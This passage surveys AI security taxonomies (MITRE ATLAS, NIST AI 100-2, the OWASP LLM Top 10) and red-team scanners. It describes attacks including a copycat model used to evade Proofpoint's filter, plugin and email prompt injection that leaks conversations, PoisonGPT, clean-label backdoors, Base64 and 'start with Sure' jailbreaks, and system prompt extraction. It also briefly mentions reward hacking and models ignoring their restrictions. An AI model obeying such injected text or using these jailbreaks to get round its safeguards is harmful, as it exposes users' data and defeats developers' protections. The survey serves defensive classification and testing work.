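| Train a copycat model on the emails and scores | AI Attack Staging | Very little, as this happens on the attacker's own computer |
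| Search the copy for content that earns a good score | AI Attack Staging | Very little, for the same reason |
| Send malicious emails with that content through the real system | Defense Evasion | Check emails in a second way that does not depend on the score |

Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer learned only whether each message arrived. A numerical score reveals much more, because the attacker can see whether a change helped a little even when the message is still blocked. Once their copy of Proofpoint's model was good enough, Pearce and Landers could test as many versions of a message as they liked without Proofpoint seeing any of them.

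The 2020 matrix had no column for the two offline steps. Its closest entry, on using a model's public interface to make a copycat, was under exfiltration, which implied that the copy was the attacker's goal. Microsoft had noticed the problem by the launch, when it wrote that model stealing is usually a step towards evasion and not the final goal. The order matters to defenders because they could stop this attack only in the first two steps and the last one. The easiest fix was to remove the scores from the headers.

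The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634. This is probably the entry Microsoft meant when it said that the first CVE for a machine-learning component in a commercial system appeared in 2020.

### Language models arrive

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On November 6, 2023, MITRE (2023) announced new ATLAS techniques and case studies for generative AI, developed with Microsoft. In late October, MITRE had added two tactics from ATT&CK, privilege escalation and credential access, to the data file, bringing the total to 14, twice as many as in the original matrix.

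MITRE highlighted three cases, all from 2023. In the first, text on a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and send the user's conversation history to the attacker, much as an email later did to Copilot in EchoLeak. In the second, called PoisonGPT, researchers altered a language model so that it gave false information and uploaded it to the largest public site for sharing models. The third involved MathGPT, an application that answered maths questions using OpenAI's GPT-3. Users could inject prompts that exposed its secret GPT-3 key, which an attacker could have used to run up charges on the application's account.

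MITRE does not mention a criminal profiting from any of these cases in its descriptions. Like most of the 2020 cases, they were demonstrations that an attack was possible. PoisonGPT is a supply chain attack, the category no organisation had chosen in the interviews three years earlier.

### How an entry gets in

Anyone could propose a case study by email, and MITRE also invited corrections through GitHub, which hosted the project. The *Case Studies Page* required that the attack compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system, that the target be a commercial system in real use, and that the person submitting the case have permission to share the information. Another version of the page was narrower and required evasion, poisoning, model replication, or a software bug that enabled one of them.

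At first, Microsoft and MITRE decided what went into the catalogue. They said they had vetted the initial entries as effective against working systems. MITRE's rules for ATT&CK give an idea of how it handles submissions in general. It tells contributors that it cannot guarantee to include a proposal, prefers to strengthen existing entries, and will not create a new technique for an example that an existing one covers. In 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research programme whose participants include CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, added new ways for outsiders to submit techniques and case studies to ATLAS.

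The standard for techniques was looser than the standard for cases. The 2020 matrix includes membership inference and model inversion, for instance, but none of the eleven cases from that year involved either. The instructions say "Only known bad is listed", but an attack could evidently be "known" from a research paper. An early description of ATLAS explicitly listed "the state of the possible from academic research" as one of its sources. By November 2023, MITRE's definition no longer included that phrase and mentioned only real attacks and realistic demonstrations. MITRE later began to label techniques by maturity, so readers can tell which are merely feasible and which attackers have used.

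### Is demonstration a good test?

Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's AI research centre, defended the approach in the 2020 interview, arguing that people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability will "never get anywhere". The Berkeley grid partly supports his argument, since it included categories for attacks that nobody had much reason to carry out. A case study at least proves that someone got the attack to work on a real product. In the Cylance case, researchers attached features of harmless files to malware. This exploited a second model whose favourable verdicts overrode the first, so an academic who tested only the main model would have missed it.

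But the requirement excludes some real attacks as well as speculation. Criminals do not write up their methods, and a company that has suffered an attack may not give permission to publish it. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites a set of 15 interviews with practitioners that produced evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI in the wild, which are rarely presented at conferences. Security researchers and vendors gain reputation and customers by publishing attacks, so the catalogue will tend to contain what they find interesting. The group was also small in the early days, and the people who demonstrated attacks overlapped closely with the people who catalogued them. Will Pearce, for example, reported the Proofpoint attack and was on the first list of Microsoft contributors to the matrix, though nothing suggests that anyone acted improperly.

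MITRE saw the problem with secrecy from the start. Clancy argued in 2020 that companies would share incidents only with a neutral party that could protect their privacy, and that MITRE could be that party. By late 2023, MITRE was developing protected and anonymous reporting. Victims might then report incidents they want to keep private, but outsiders would have to trust MITRE's account of them.

Delay is harder to avoid, because someone has to build a new kind of system, put it into commercial use, attack it and publish the result before MITRE can write an entry. With language models this took about a year, during which many companies connected them to their own data. A team that planned its defences from ATLAS alone in the summer of 2023 would have found plenty about image classifiers and malware detectors, but not the language model techniques that MITRE added that autumn.

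In November 2023 MITRE also widened its incident sharing to cover reliability, robustness and safety, which brought back some of what Microsoft had listed as unintended failures in 2019. It did not widen the matrix in the same way. In the 2026 data file, the descriptions of all 16 tactics begin with "The adversary is", so a company could report a case of reward hacking to MITRE but would find no tactic to file it under.

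## 2019 to 2025: NIST writes a standard vocabulary

NIST released its first draft of definitions for public comment in 2019, a year before Microsoft and MITRE released their matrix. The draft was IR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns et al., 2019). Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, and the other four authors were MITRE staff at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), so MITRE had people on both projects.

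The NIST group worked from the academic literature, whereas the matrix team had looked at attacks on working systems. It searched for survey papers by keyword, read more than a dozen and kept the ideas and terms that came up most often. The sources included the Berkeley papers, and the glossary lists their term "causative attack" as a synonym for a poisoning attack.

The taxonomy in IR 8269 has three branches: attacks, defences and consequences. Other taxonomies had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated consequences from intent because a defence can change the outcome. An attacker who wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, for example, may only lower the model's confidence that it is a stop sign. The consequences branch could also have covered unintended harm, but the group limited the draft to deliberate attacks and left out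 design flaws and biased data.

### Objections from Carnegie Mellon

In January 2020, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute sent NIST a long response titled *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. They argued that the draft followed the academic literature too closely to be much use to people who run real systems.

Their main example was a model that counts the people in a video and can save a picture of each one. At a door that staff open with a badge and a PIN, a missed person may be an intruder, and the saved pictures help auditors. In a pharmacy queue, a missed person only makes a staffing forecast less accurate, but the saved pictures violate customers' privacy. If winter hats cause the model to miscount, that is a security problem at the door but only an accuracy problem in the pharmacy, even if someone designs a hat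 to fool the camera. The three researchers concluded that what counts as a security violation depends on the owner's security policy, and that the intentions of the person in the hat are not enough to decide it.

They also found attacks that the draft had no term for. Operators often keep benchmark data to check that a model still works. An attacker who tampers with this data could make a healthy model look as if it were failing, so that the owner wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model look healthy.

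The draft defined some terms too narrowly. It described poisoning as an attempt to increase the number of misclassified examples, which excluded attacks on systems that do not classify anything. Other definitions conflicted with NIST's general glossary, where "availability" meant timely and reliable access to information. In the draft, it could also cover a loss of accuracy. The draft also used "technique" differently from ATT&CK, even though it had four authors from MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK.

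NIST never finished IR 8269. Staff were still reviewing comments more than ten months after the deadline, according to NCCoE's *artificial intelligence adversarial machine learning*, a project page archived in December 2020. NIST withdrew the draft on March 8, 2023, and released a replacement, AI 100-2, the same day.

### The authors of the replacement

Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University wrote the first draft of AI 100-2. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the AI security company Robust Intelligence joined them for the final version, which NIST published in January 2024 as the 2023 edition. Anderson had previously co-written *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which criticized unrealistic research in the field.

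The 2025 edition came out in March and added two authors from government bodies that study advanced models, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. Cisco had already bought Robust Intelligence, and NIST reissued the file on April 1 with corrected affiliations.

Cisco promoted the new edition on its blog, where it recommended "a real-time prompt injection detection solution" among other measures. AI security companies sell such products. But Vassilev and colleagues warn in the edition itself that attackers can fool these detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

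The new taxonomy addresses some of SEI's complaints. Poisoning now means any attack at the training stage, whatever the system does. The attacker's goals are near the top of the scheme, but by goals NIST means the security property the attacker wants to violate, whereas SEI had meant motives such as money or espionage. NIST moved further from SEI's advice on privacy. SEI had doubted that privacy was just a type of confidentiality, but the 2025 edition uses "privacy" for all breaches of confidentiality, including the theft of a company's model, because researchers in the field tend to. NIST also removed the separate branch for consequences.

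### How the 2025 edition sorts an attack

Predictive and generative systems have separate trees, which share many of the same stages, goals and capabilities.

The two main stages are training and deployment. For generative systems, training is usually split into pre-training on huge amounts of public data and fine-tuning for a particular purpose, often by different organisations. This gives attackers more places to interfere. For example, a public dataset may be just a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the domains and change their content. In the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) says an attacker may need to poison as little as about 0.001% of the data.

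Capabilities are the things an attacker can control. In both trees, they include the training data, the model and the ability to query it. The predictive tree adds control of the source code and of the inputs to a finished model. It also has a restriction called "label limit", for attackers who can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. The generative tree adds "resource control", meaning control of documents or web pages the model will process.

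NIST uses "gray-box" for attackers whose knowledge falls between white-box and black-box, such as one who knows a model's architecture but not the values it learned in training.

The goals are the main headings of the index, which was new in 2025. The table shows the whole index with shortened codes. A full code looks like NISTAML.011.

| Heading | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
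| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning .011; clean-label poisoning .012; data poisoning .013; energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018 |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning .012; clean-label backdoor .021; evasion .022; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; black-box evasion .025; model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; misaligned outputs .027 |
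| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction .031; reconstruction .032; membership inference .033; property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; membership inference .033; prompt extraction .035; leaking information from user interactions .036; training data attacks .037; data extraction .038; compromising connected resources .039 |
| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection .018 |
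| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make a model consume unusually large amounts of time or power. Reconstruction recovers people's data, while property inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. Prompt extraction steals a developer's standing instructions to a model. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few fixed requests, such as one to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of these instructions in some tests.

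The supply chain heading is out of place in a list of goals. Attackers use the supply chain to get into a system, usually to violate one of the other properties.

### Two attacks and their codes

Suppose a company trains a malware detector on files that strangers submit to a sharing site. Antivirus software labels the files, so an attacker can add files but not choose their labels. The attacker hides a small, distinctive pattern in many harmless files and submits them. The software correctly labels them as harmless, and the detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless files. Later the attacker puts the same pattern into malware, and the detector classifies it as harmless.

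In NIST's scheme, this is an attack on a predictive system that begins in training. The goal is an integrity violation, because the attacker wants a wrong answer and not a useless detector. The attacker controls some training data and some later inputs, with a label limit. These answers lead to "clean-label backdoor", NISTAML.021. Changing one of them changes the code:

- If the attacker can choose the labels too, it is backdoor poisoning (.023).
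- If there is no hidden pattern and the attacker wants one particular file to pass, it is targeted poisoning (.024).
- If the attacker wants the detector to fail on everything, it is clean-label poisoning, under availability (.012).
- If the attacker leaves training alone and alters the malware until it passes, it is evasion (.022), or black-box evasion (.025) if the attacker can only send queries and see the results.

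Like the Berkeley group's targeted attack on SpamBayes, a clean-label backdoor may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. In experiments on malware detectors, such a backdoor also defeated two methods of cleaning training data.

The predictive tree works less well for crude attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, some by people wearing masks. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues include both as real-world evasion, but wearing a wig has little in common with the calculated changes that most of their discussion of evasion covers. They also report a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were deliberate attempts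 at evasion that used simple methods such as cropping and blurring.

A user attacking a generative model, such as a chatbot, might take a request that the developer trained the model to refuse and write it in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The model learned to decode Base64 from its training data, but its safety training covered mostly ordinary language, so it can interpret the request but does not refuse it. Vassilev and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization". Other jailbreaks make the model's safety training conflict with its training to follow instructions, for example by telling it to begin its answer with "Sure".

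The Base64 attack takes place at deployment, needs only query access and no knowledge of the model's internals, and aims at misuse. NIST's text classifies it as direct prompting, then more narrowly as a jailbreak, as mismatched generalization and finally as "special encoding". But the most specific code for it is NISTAML.018, prompt injection, which also covers role-playing tricks and users who extract a developer's instructions. That code appears under four different goals, so a record that contains only the code leaves out both the method and the purpose.

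The index also has gaps. The diagram of attacks on generative AI includes "fine-tuning circumvention", which means retraining a model to remove its refusals, but the index has no code for it. The text uses codes .016 and .017 for ways of disrupting a system through indirect prompt injection, but neither code is in the index. In June 2025 NIST acknowledged an error on the first page of the index and said it would correct it in a later revision.

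### What NIST wants the index for

In the slides, Vassilev calls AI 100-2 a "foundational standard" and says the index should let people refer precisely to particular attacks and defences. Vassilev also expects the index to help companies build products that check compliance, help universities design courses, support a future programming interface for the taxonomy and make the document easier to read.

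A compliance product might run a set of attacks against a chatbot and list the result under each code. This would let a buyer compare two products whose makers use different names for the same attack. But a code identifies only the kind of attack, so a tool that tries ten well-known jailbreaks and one that spends a week searching for new ones could both report a test of NISTAML.018. Vassilev and colleagues complain that the field lacks reliable benchmarks and that published results are routinely impossible to compare. Compliance is also an ambitious use for a voluntary document whose codes may change. The slides describe it as "maintained annually", but there was no edition between January 2024 and March 2025, and the next draft came 20 months later.

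### Misuse as a goal

Availability, integrity and privacy concern harm to a system or to the people who rely on it. In the Base64 example, the chatbot keeps working, nobody changes its data and no secret leaks. The user gets what they asked for, and any victim is probably someone who has never used the chatbot. NIST therefore added misuse as a category for generative systems, in preliminary form in the 2023 edition. Vassilev and colleagues define misuse as deliberately getting round technical restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. These restrictions include standing instructions and training that teaches a model to refuse.

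A jailbreak arguably fits under integrity already. NIST's definition of an integrity violation covers any attack that makes a generative system work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. The separate heading is still useful because it shows that a developer may be protecting outsiders from the user, whereas most security measures protect the system and its users from outsiders.

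The definition also means NIST doesn't have to decide which uses are harmful. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the same techniques often work against different restrictions, so they can classify the techniques and leave the restrictions to developers. The drawback is that misuse then requires a restriction to break. If a developer releases a model with no restrictions and someone uses it to write malware, NIST's definition doesn't cover it. Cisco's blog post, by two of the same authors, describes misuse as turning a model's capabilities to malicious ends by creating harmful content, which would include this case. Two people counting misuse incidents could therefore get very different totals depending on which definition they used.

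The misuse category brought the taxonomy closer to AI safety, since developers use the same restrictions to stop models from helping with dangerous activities. Vassilev and colleagues think resistance to attacks has a role in safety, but they don't treat adversarial machine learning as a complete solution to safety or a branch of it. Their category covers only cases where a person deliberately tries to defeat the restrictions, and the index has no entry for a model that ignores its restrictions when nobody is trying to defeat them.

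Despite its name, "Misaligned outputs" (.027) covers integrity attacks through indirect prompt injection, such as a planted instruction that makes an assistant recommend a fraudulent product. In AI safety, misalignment usually means that a model has aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. A safety researcher who searched the index for that problem would find an entry about attackers instead. SEI's approach would have handled this kind of misalignment better because it defines a violation by the owner's policy, so an action that breaks the policy counts whether or not anyone intended it.

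### The limits of known defences

Vassilev and colleagues say openly that many defences work badly. Modern cryptography often relies on methods proved secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and attackers often find a way round them later.

Vassilev and colleagues identify three kinds of defence against evasion that have proved resilient. Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data, but usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but typically only for some inputs. Formal verification proves a similar guarantee mathematically,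 but is too slow for large models. Building a reliable detector of attacks is as hard as building a model that resists them.

Privacy has a stronger defence in differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness so that no single person's record makes much difference to the result. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(same result without it)

A smaller ε gives more privacy and usually less accuracy. If ε is 1, your record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which in this formula allows a factor of more than 300 million. Actual privacy may be much better than this worst case but is hard to measure. Differential privacy does nothing to stop model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

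Prompt injection is harder to prevent because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Vassilev and colleagues describe current models as highly vulnerable to direct attacks and say that no defence fully stops indirect ones. They suggest that designers assume a model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it and, for example, withhold sensitive permissions from a model that reads untrusted material.

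Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rarer but leaves any chance of it, some prompt will trigger it. This does not mean that an attacker can find that prompt in a reasonable time. They therefore recommend testing, which can make an attack too much effort for most people, but advise organisations not to rely on it alone where the stakes are high. In the slides, Vassilev describes such impossibility results as "making security intractable". The edition's more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, since a system can be worth protecting even if nobody can make it perfectly secure. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of the mathematician Kurt Gödel to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

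The edition deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, given all these attacks and weak defences.

### Agents in 2025

The 2025 edition has only a two-paragraph section on AI agents. Vassilev and colleagues describe an agent as software that prompts a model, carries out the action the model chooses, such as running code, and feeds the result into the next prompt. Attackers could use familiar methods like indirect prompt injection to do new kinds of damage, such as running their own code or stealing data from the computer where the agent runs.

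The index has no separate codes for agents. It gives a planted instruction the same code, NISTAML.015, whether the instruction makes a chatbot write a false summary or makes an agent run an attacker's program. This is consistent, because the method is the same, but a company that records only the method cannot tell a nuisance from a serious break-in.

Vassilev and colleagues say they cover agents only briefly because security research on them was still at an early stage. They list two sets of tests, AgentDojo for prompt injection and AgentHarm for jailbreaks. The slides also mention work with OWASP on agent threats. NIST first gave agents their own index in the draft of November 2026.

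In every agent risk that the 2025 section describes, an attacker takes control of the agent, but the advice on defences is broader. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that developers assume a model may take any undesirable action it is able to take. Limiting an agent's permissions for this reason also limits the damage from harmful actions that no attacker requested.

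## 2023 and 2024: OWASP ranks the risks of language-model applications

In 2023, OWASP's list for language models went from a weekend project to a first edition in a few months, whereas NIST took more than three years to replace its first draft taxonomy.

Steve Wilson started OWASP's list for language-model applications while he was chief product officer at the software security company Contrast Security. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter from a book for developers, Wilson recalls finding plenty of research on AI security in general but little organised work on language models. He collected papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them. He then showed it a few entries from OWASP's Top 10 for web applications and asked for a draft in the same format. The format was therefore set before any volunteer had proposed a risk. Wilson sent the draft to Jeff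 Williams, who had written the first web list in 2001 and was now Contrast Security's chief technology officer. Williams was encouraging, though Wilson had not mentioned that ChatGPT wrote most of it.

OWASP approved the project in May. Wilson had expected about ten people to be interested, but just under 500 had joined the main chat channel, he said in Security Boulevard's *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023). The team gave itself eight weeks to produce the list because software teams had very little guidance. "The most important thing is to get something out", Wilson said in ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*.

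Volunteers spent a month brainstorming and wrote up 43 threats, which they cut to ten in several rounds of voting, according to OWASP (2023). The volunteers came from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from universities, and from many companies that sell security products. A public draft dated July 1 had separate entries for insecure plugins (extensions that let a model use other services) and for the permissions that plugins pass to each other (OWASP, 2023). The August edition combined the two and added model theft in the freed slot.

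John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core team, explained the ranking in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it. Insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plugins. The 2023 ranks therefore partly measured how many applications a risk could affect, which is different from how often attacks happen or how much damage they do.

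### Voting on a second edition

In April 2024, OWASP (2024) published a timetable for the next edition. Members would vote on the existing entries, propose new ones, vote on those, merge the remaining entries and then rank them. By June there were 34 proposals, including several rewrites of existing entries. OWASP (2024) described them all in the project's newsletter and asked whether the Top 10 should become a Top 20 or even a Top 40, and how to make the list easier to use for readers with too much information and a "(very !) low attention span". The list stayed at ten entries, apparently to keep it easy to use.

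In late September, OWASP's planning page *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) marked insecure plugin design "DEPRECATE" and listed four new entries under consideration: retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), backdoor attacks, system prompt leakage and insecure design. OWASP (2024) then held a final vote on twelve candidates, in which each voter could choose ten. Voters in such a system mainly decide which two risks to leave out. They give an urgent risk the same mark as one that barely deserves a place, so the result is a better guide to which risks belong on the list than to their order.

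Wilson also wanted the list to rest on data, as OWASP's other lists do, according to an article reposted on malware.news. The project asked companies and researchers for data between May 20 and June 30. But when the new edition came out in November, Wilson described a process of brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals. OWASP did not test its members' judgement against a large set of recorded incidents until the 2026 edition.

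### The two editions side by side

OWASP calls the second edition the 2025 list, although it appeared in November 2024. The reasons in the table come mostly from OWASP's announcement (2024) and Wilson's comments in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security*, a blog post by a company that sells AI security products, traces where the dropped entries went.

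| 2023 rank and name | 2025 rank and name | Change, with any reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1. Prompt injection | Same rank |
| 2. Insecure output handling | 5. Improper output handling | Renamed, after the project asked for names without words like "insecure" |
| 3. Training data poisoning | 4. Data and model poisoning | New name also mentions models |
| 4. Model denial of service | 10. Unbounded consumption | Widened to cover resource management and unexpected costs |
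| 5. Supply chain vulnerabilities | 3. Supply chain | Raised: mostly theoretical in 2023, but poisoned models and datasets had since caused real trouble |
| 6. Sensitive information disclosure | 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Raised: repeated leaks as more organisations adopted the technology |
| 7. Insecure plugin design | None | Dropped, with parts moved to excessive agency |
| 8. Excessive agency | 6. Excessive agency | Expanded: agents act with less human oversight |
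| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | Replaced, with overreliance now a related issue |
| 10. Model theft | None | Theft through queries moved to unbounded consumption |
| None | 7. System prompt leakage | Added: real exploits and strong demand from members |
| None | 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Added: requests for guidance on RAG |

The 2023 entry on model theft covered intruders breaking into the place where a company stores its model, disgruntled employees leaking it, and outsiders copying its behaviour by sending queries. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* justifies the merger by saying that overloading a service, running up its bills and cloning its model all depend on an application that lets people use the model without limits. That is true of cloning by query, and a cap on requests helps against all three, but it doesn't stop an employee from copying the model file.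 The new entry's examples leave out break-ins and insider leaks, although some advice about controlling access to stored models remains. Developers who rent a model lose little from this change, but a company that has trained its own could now read all ten entries without finding a description of the most direct way to steal it.

In 2023, OWASP's "Overreliance" entry was about people and organisations trusting a model's output without checking it. According to one of the proposals in June 2024, the entry mixed up two things, since trusting a model does not cause it to make up facts. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* treats false output as the main problem and excessive trust as something that makes the damage worse. Its examples include Air Canada, which a customer successfully sued after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information. Under the heading "Example Attack Scenarios", OWASP also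 describes a medical chatbot that harms patients through poor advice, and notes that this harm did not require an attacker.

**System prompt leakage.** Many developers had assumed that users could not see the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, and some put passwords in it. In its July newsletter, OWASP (2024) suggested covering the problem under three existing entries (prompt injection, output handling and sensitive information disclosure) instead of giving it its own. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* partly supports that view, stating that disclosure of the prompt "does not present the real risk". The real faults are keeping secrets in the prompt and relying on the model to enforce rules that ordinary software should enforce. The entry gives developers useful advice, but its name describes a symptom, and a team that concentrates on hiding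 its prompt could leave both faults in place.

**Vector and embedding weaknesses.** A RAG system like Copilot's usually turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system finds the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the question and gives them to the model. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers faults in how a system creates, stores or retrieves these numbers, which can let an attacker insert harmful content or read private material. Wilson called this the biggest development in the new list, because some form of RAG had become the default design for company applications. RAG is also the first remedy that OWASP recommends for misinformation, the ninth risk on the list, so a developer who follows that advice becomes exposed to these weaknesses.

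### What ten ranked places do to a list

OWASP's list has only ten entries, so prompt leakage and vector weaknesses replaced plugins and model theft. The removal of model theft is therefore not evidence that attackers had lost interest in it. Backdoor attacks and insecure design reached the last round but did not get entries. OWASP's short description of data and model poisoning does mention backdoors, so the list still covers that risk within a larger category, although the ten names alone don't show this.

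The basis for the ranks is also unclear. Infosecurity Magazine describes the entries as listed "in order of criticality", but describes OWASP's Top 10s in general as lists of the most common issues. These orders can differ, because a rare problem may do more damage than a common one. Model denial of service was renamed and fell from fourth place to tenth in the same edition for which OWASP called unexpected costs "a pressing issue" in large deployments. The ranks do not show whether the risk had shrunk, other risks had grown or different people had voted.

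The right order for addressing the risks depends on what the application does, although a ranking encourages busy teams to start at the top. That is sensible if a team knows nothing else about its application. A public chatbot that answers questions from a shop's published catalogue has few secrets to disclose, so the tenth risk, a huge bill from automated queries, may matter more than the second, disclosure of sensitive information. A team building an agent that can make payments should probably start with excessive agency, which ranks sixth. Sotiropoulos's explanation of the 2023 ranks supports this, since a risk could rank low simply because many applications lacked the feature that caused it.

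The intended reader also determines what the list leaves out. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that OWASP wrote it for software developers, who connect "critical systems and data" to language models. These developers usually cannot retrain the model or inspect how its maker trained it, so the 2023 edition advises them to treat it like an untrusted user. It recommends giving the model as few permissions as possible, checking its output before other software acts on it, and having a person approve sensitive actions such as sending email.

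This advice works even when nobody knows why a model misbehaved. OWASP's 2023 definition of excessive agency applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", whether the cause is an injected instruction, a badly written prompt or a poor model. But the list offers little to the model's maker, who could address the cause.

The OWASP list also offers little protection to outsiders. Five of the 34 proposals in 2024 concerned people who use AI against others, for example by cloning a voice to commit fraud, but none of the five became an entry. NIST had covered some of these cases by adding misuse as an attacker's goal, but someone who clones a voice may be using an application exactly as its developer built it.

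"Alignment & Value Mismatch" did not become an entry either. Despite its name, the proposal was mainly about replies that break an organisation's policies, such as abuse or biased statements, and not about a model with aims of its own. A proposal called "Agent Autonomy Escalation" came closer to that subject. It described agents that gain more control than anyone intended, through a configuration mistake or an attack. The July newsletter discussed agents in connection with excessive agency, and the 2025 edition covered them mainly under that entry. OWASP published a separate list for agents a year later.

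### Causes, effects and design faults

The list mixes causes, effects and design faults. Prompt injection is a cause of model misbehavior, and sensitive information disclosure is an effect. Excessive agency is a design fault that may exist for years without causing harm. A single incident can involve all three.

MathGPT, the maths application whose secret GPT-3 key users could expose by injecting prompts, is a good example. An analyst could label the incident in four ways under the 2025 edition:

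- *Prompt injection*, because that is how it started. The matching defence is to make malicious prompts less likely to work.
- *Sensitive information disclosure*, because the key leaked. The owner should replace it.
- *Excessive agency*, because nothing a user typed into a maths tool should have been able to reach the key. The developer should move it out of reach.
- *Unbounded consumption*, because a thief could have used the key to run up charges. A spending limit would reduce the loss.

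Each label is correct and leads to a different repair, so the overlap can help a developer who reads all four entries, but it makes incidents harder to count. Suppose an analyst has records of 100 data leaks, 60 of which began with prompt injection. If the analyst files every leak by its effect, sensitive information disclosure has 100 incidents and prompt injection has none. If the analyst instead files the 60 leaks under their known cause, prompt injection ranks first. Allowing several labels per incident avoids this choice, but then the category totals add up to more than the number of incidents.

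OWASP's own examples overlap in the same way. In the 2023 edition, nearly the same attack appears under both prompt injection and insecure output handling. In it, a web page with hidden instructions makes a model send a user's private conversation to an attacker. The July draft had defined insecure output handling as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability", which would make it part of the prompt injection entry. In the 2025 edition, attackers find out which non-existent software packages coding assistants tend to recommend, then publish malicious packages under those names. OWASP lists this under misinformation, but a developer who installs one of these packages also has a supply chain problem.

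### Sponsors

OWASP announced a sponsorship programme alongside the 2025 edition, saying that the OWASP Foundation had limited resources and that the money would support research, guidance and education. The first eleven sponsors included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Lakera, Lasso Security, Pangea Security and Prompt Security. All eleven are technology companies that sell security products or services, and several specialise in protecting AI systems. OWASP (2025) announced nine more sponsors the following April, including ByteDance and Trend Micro.

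By early 2026, according to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment*, a year's sponsorship cost from $7,500 for a small start-up at the Silver level to $35,000 for a large company at the Gold level. Sponsors get joint webinars, badges for their websites, and their logos on each document the project produces. OWASP also publishes sponsors' descriptions of themselves, in which one sponsor advertises "99% detection accuracy".

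OWASP states in *Become A Sponsor* that "Sponsorship does not impact project governance", which "remains open and unbiased", and promises in *Donors and Project Sponsors* (2024) to keep the project neutral towards the industry. Some of its practices support this. Anyone could propose an entry, and the project published the raw results of its June 2024 vote online.

But security companies could have influence without paying. Employees of Palo Alto Networks and Snyk were already contributors in 2023, a year before the sponsorship programme began. The 2025 entry on system prompt leakage cites material from Prompt Security, and the one on misinformation cites Lasso Security, both among the first sponsors. These citations do not show that either company bought a place on the list, because such companies do much of the research on these attacks. A promise about sponsorship covers only part of the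 possible bias, because people tend to propose and vote for the problems they work on, and many people in this project worked for companies that sell solutions.

The 2025 edition does not consistently favour those companies. Excessive agency rose two places, and OWASP's main remedy for it is to remove functions and permissions, which a developer can do without buying anything. However, in March 2026, OWASP (2026) pointed out that larger companies had bought several former sponsors, including Lakera, Pangea and Prompt Security, and presented this as a sign of its frameworks' "foundational role" in shaping the AI security market. The purchases do not show that buyers valued these companies because of the list.

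## 2023 to 2026: the lists become test plans for red teams

OWASP wrote its list for developers, but toolmakers soon used its ten entries to organise automated attacks. To turn an entry into a test, a toolmaker collects or generates prompts that might cause the problem it describes, decides what counts as a failure and measures how often failures occur. A coverage table then shows which entries have tests.

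The free tool garak, which the chip company NVIDIA hosts, works this way. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes more than 190 "probes", which send prompts designed to make a model fail, and "detectors", which check the replies. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, garak collects five replies to each prompt by default. If 42 of 840 replies show the failure, the failure rate is 5%. Each probe has tags for the categories it covers, so a tester can run every probe for one OWASP entry.

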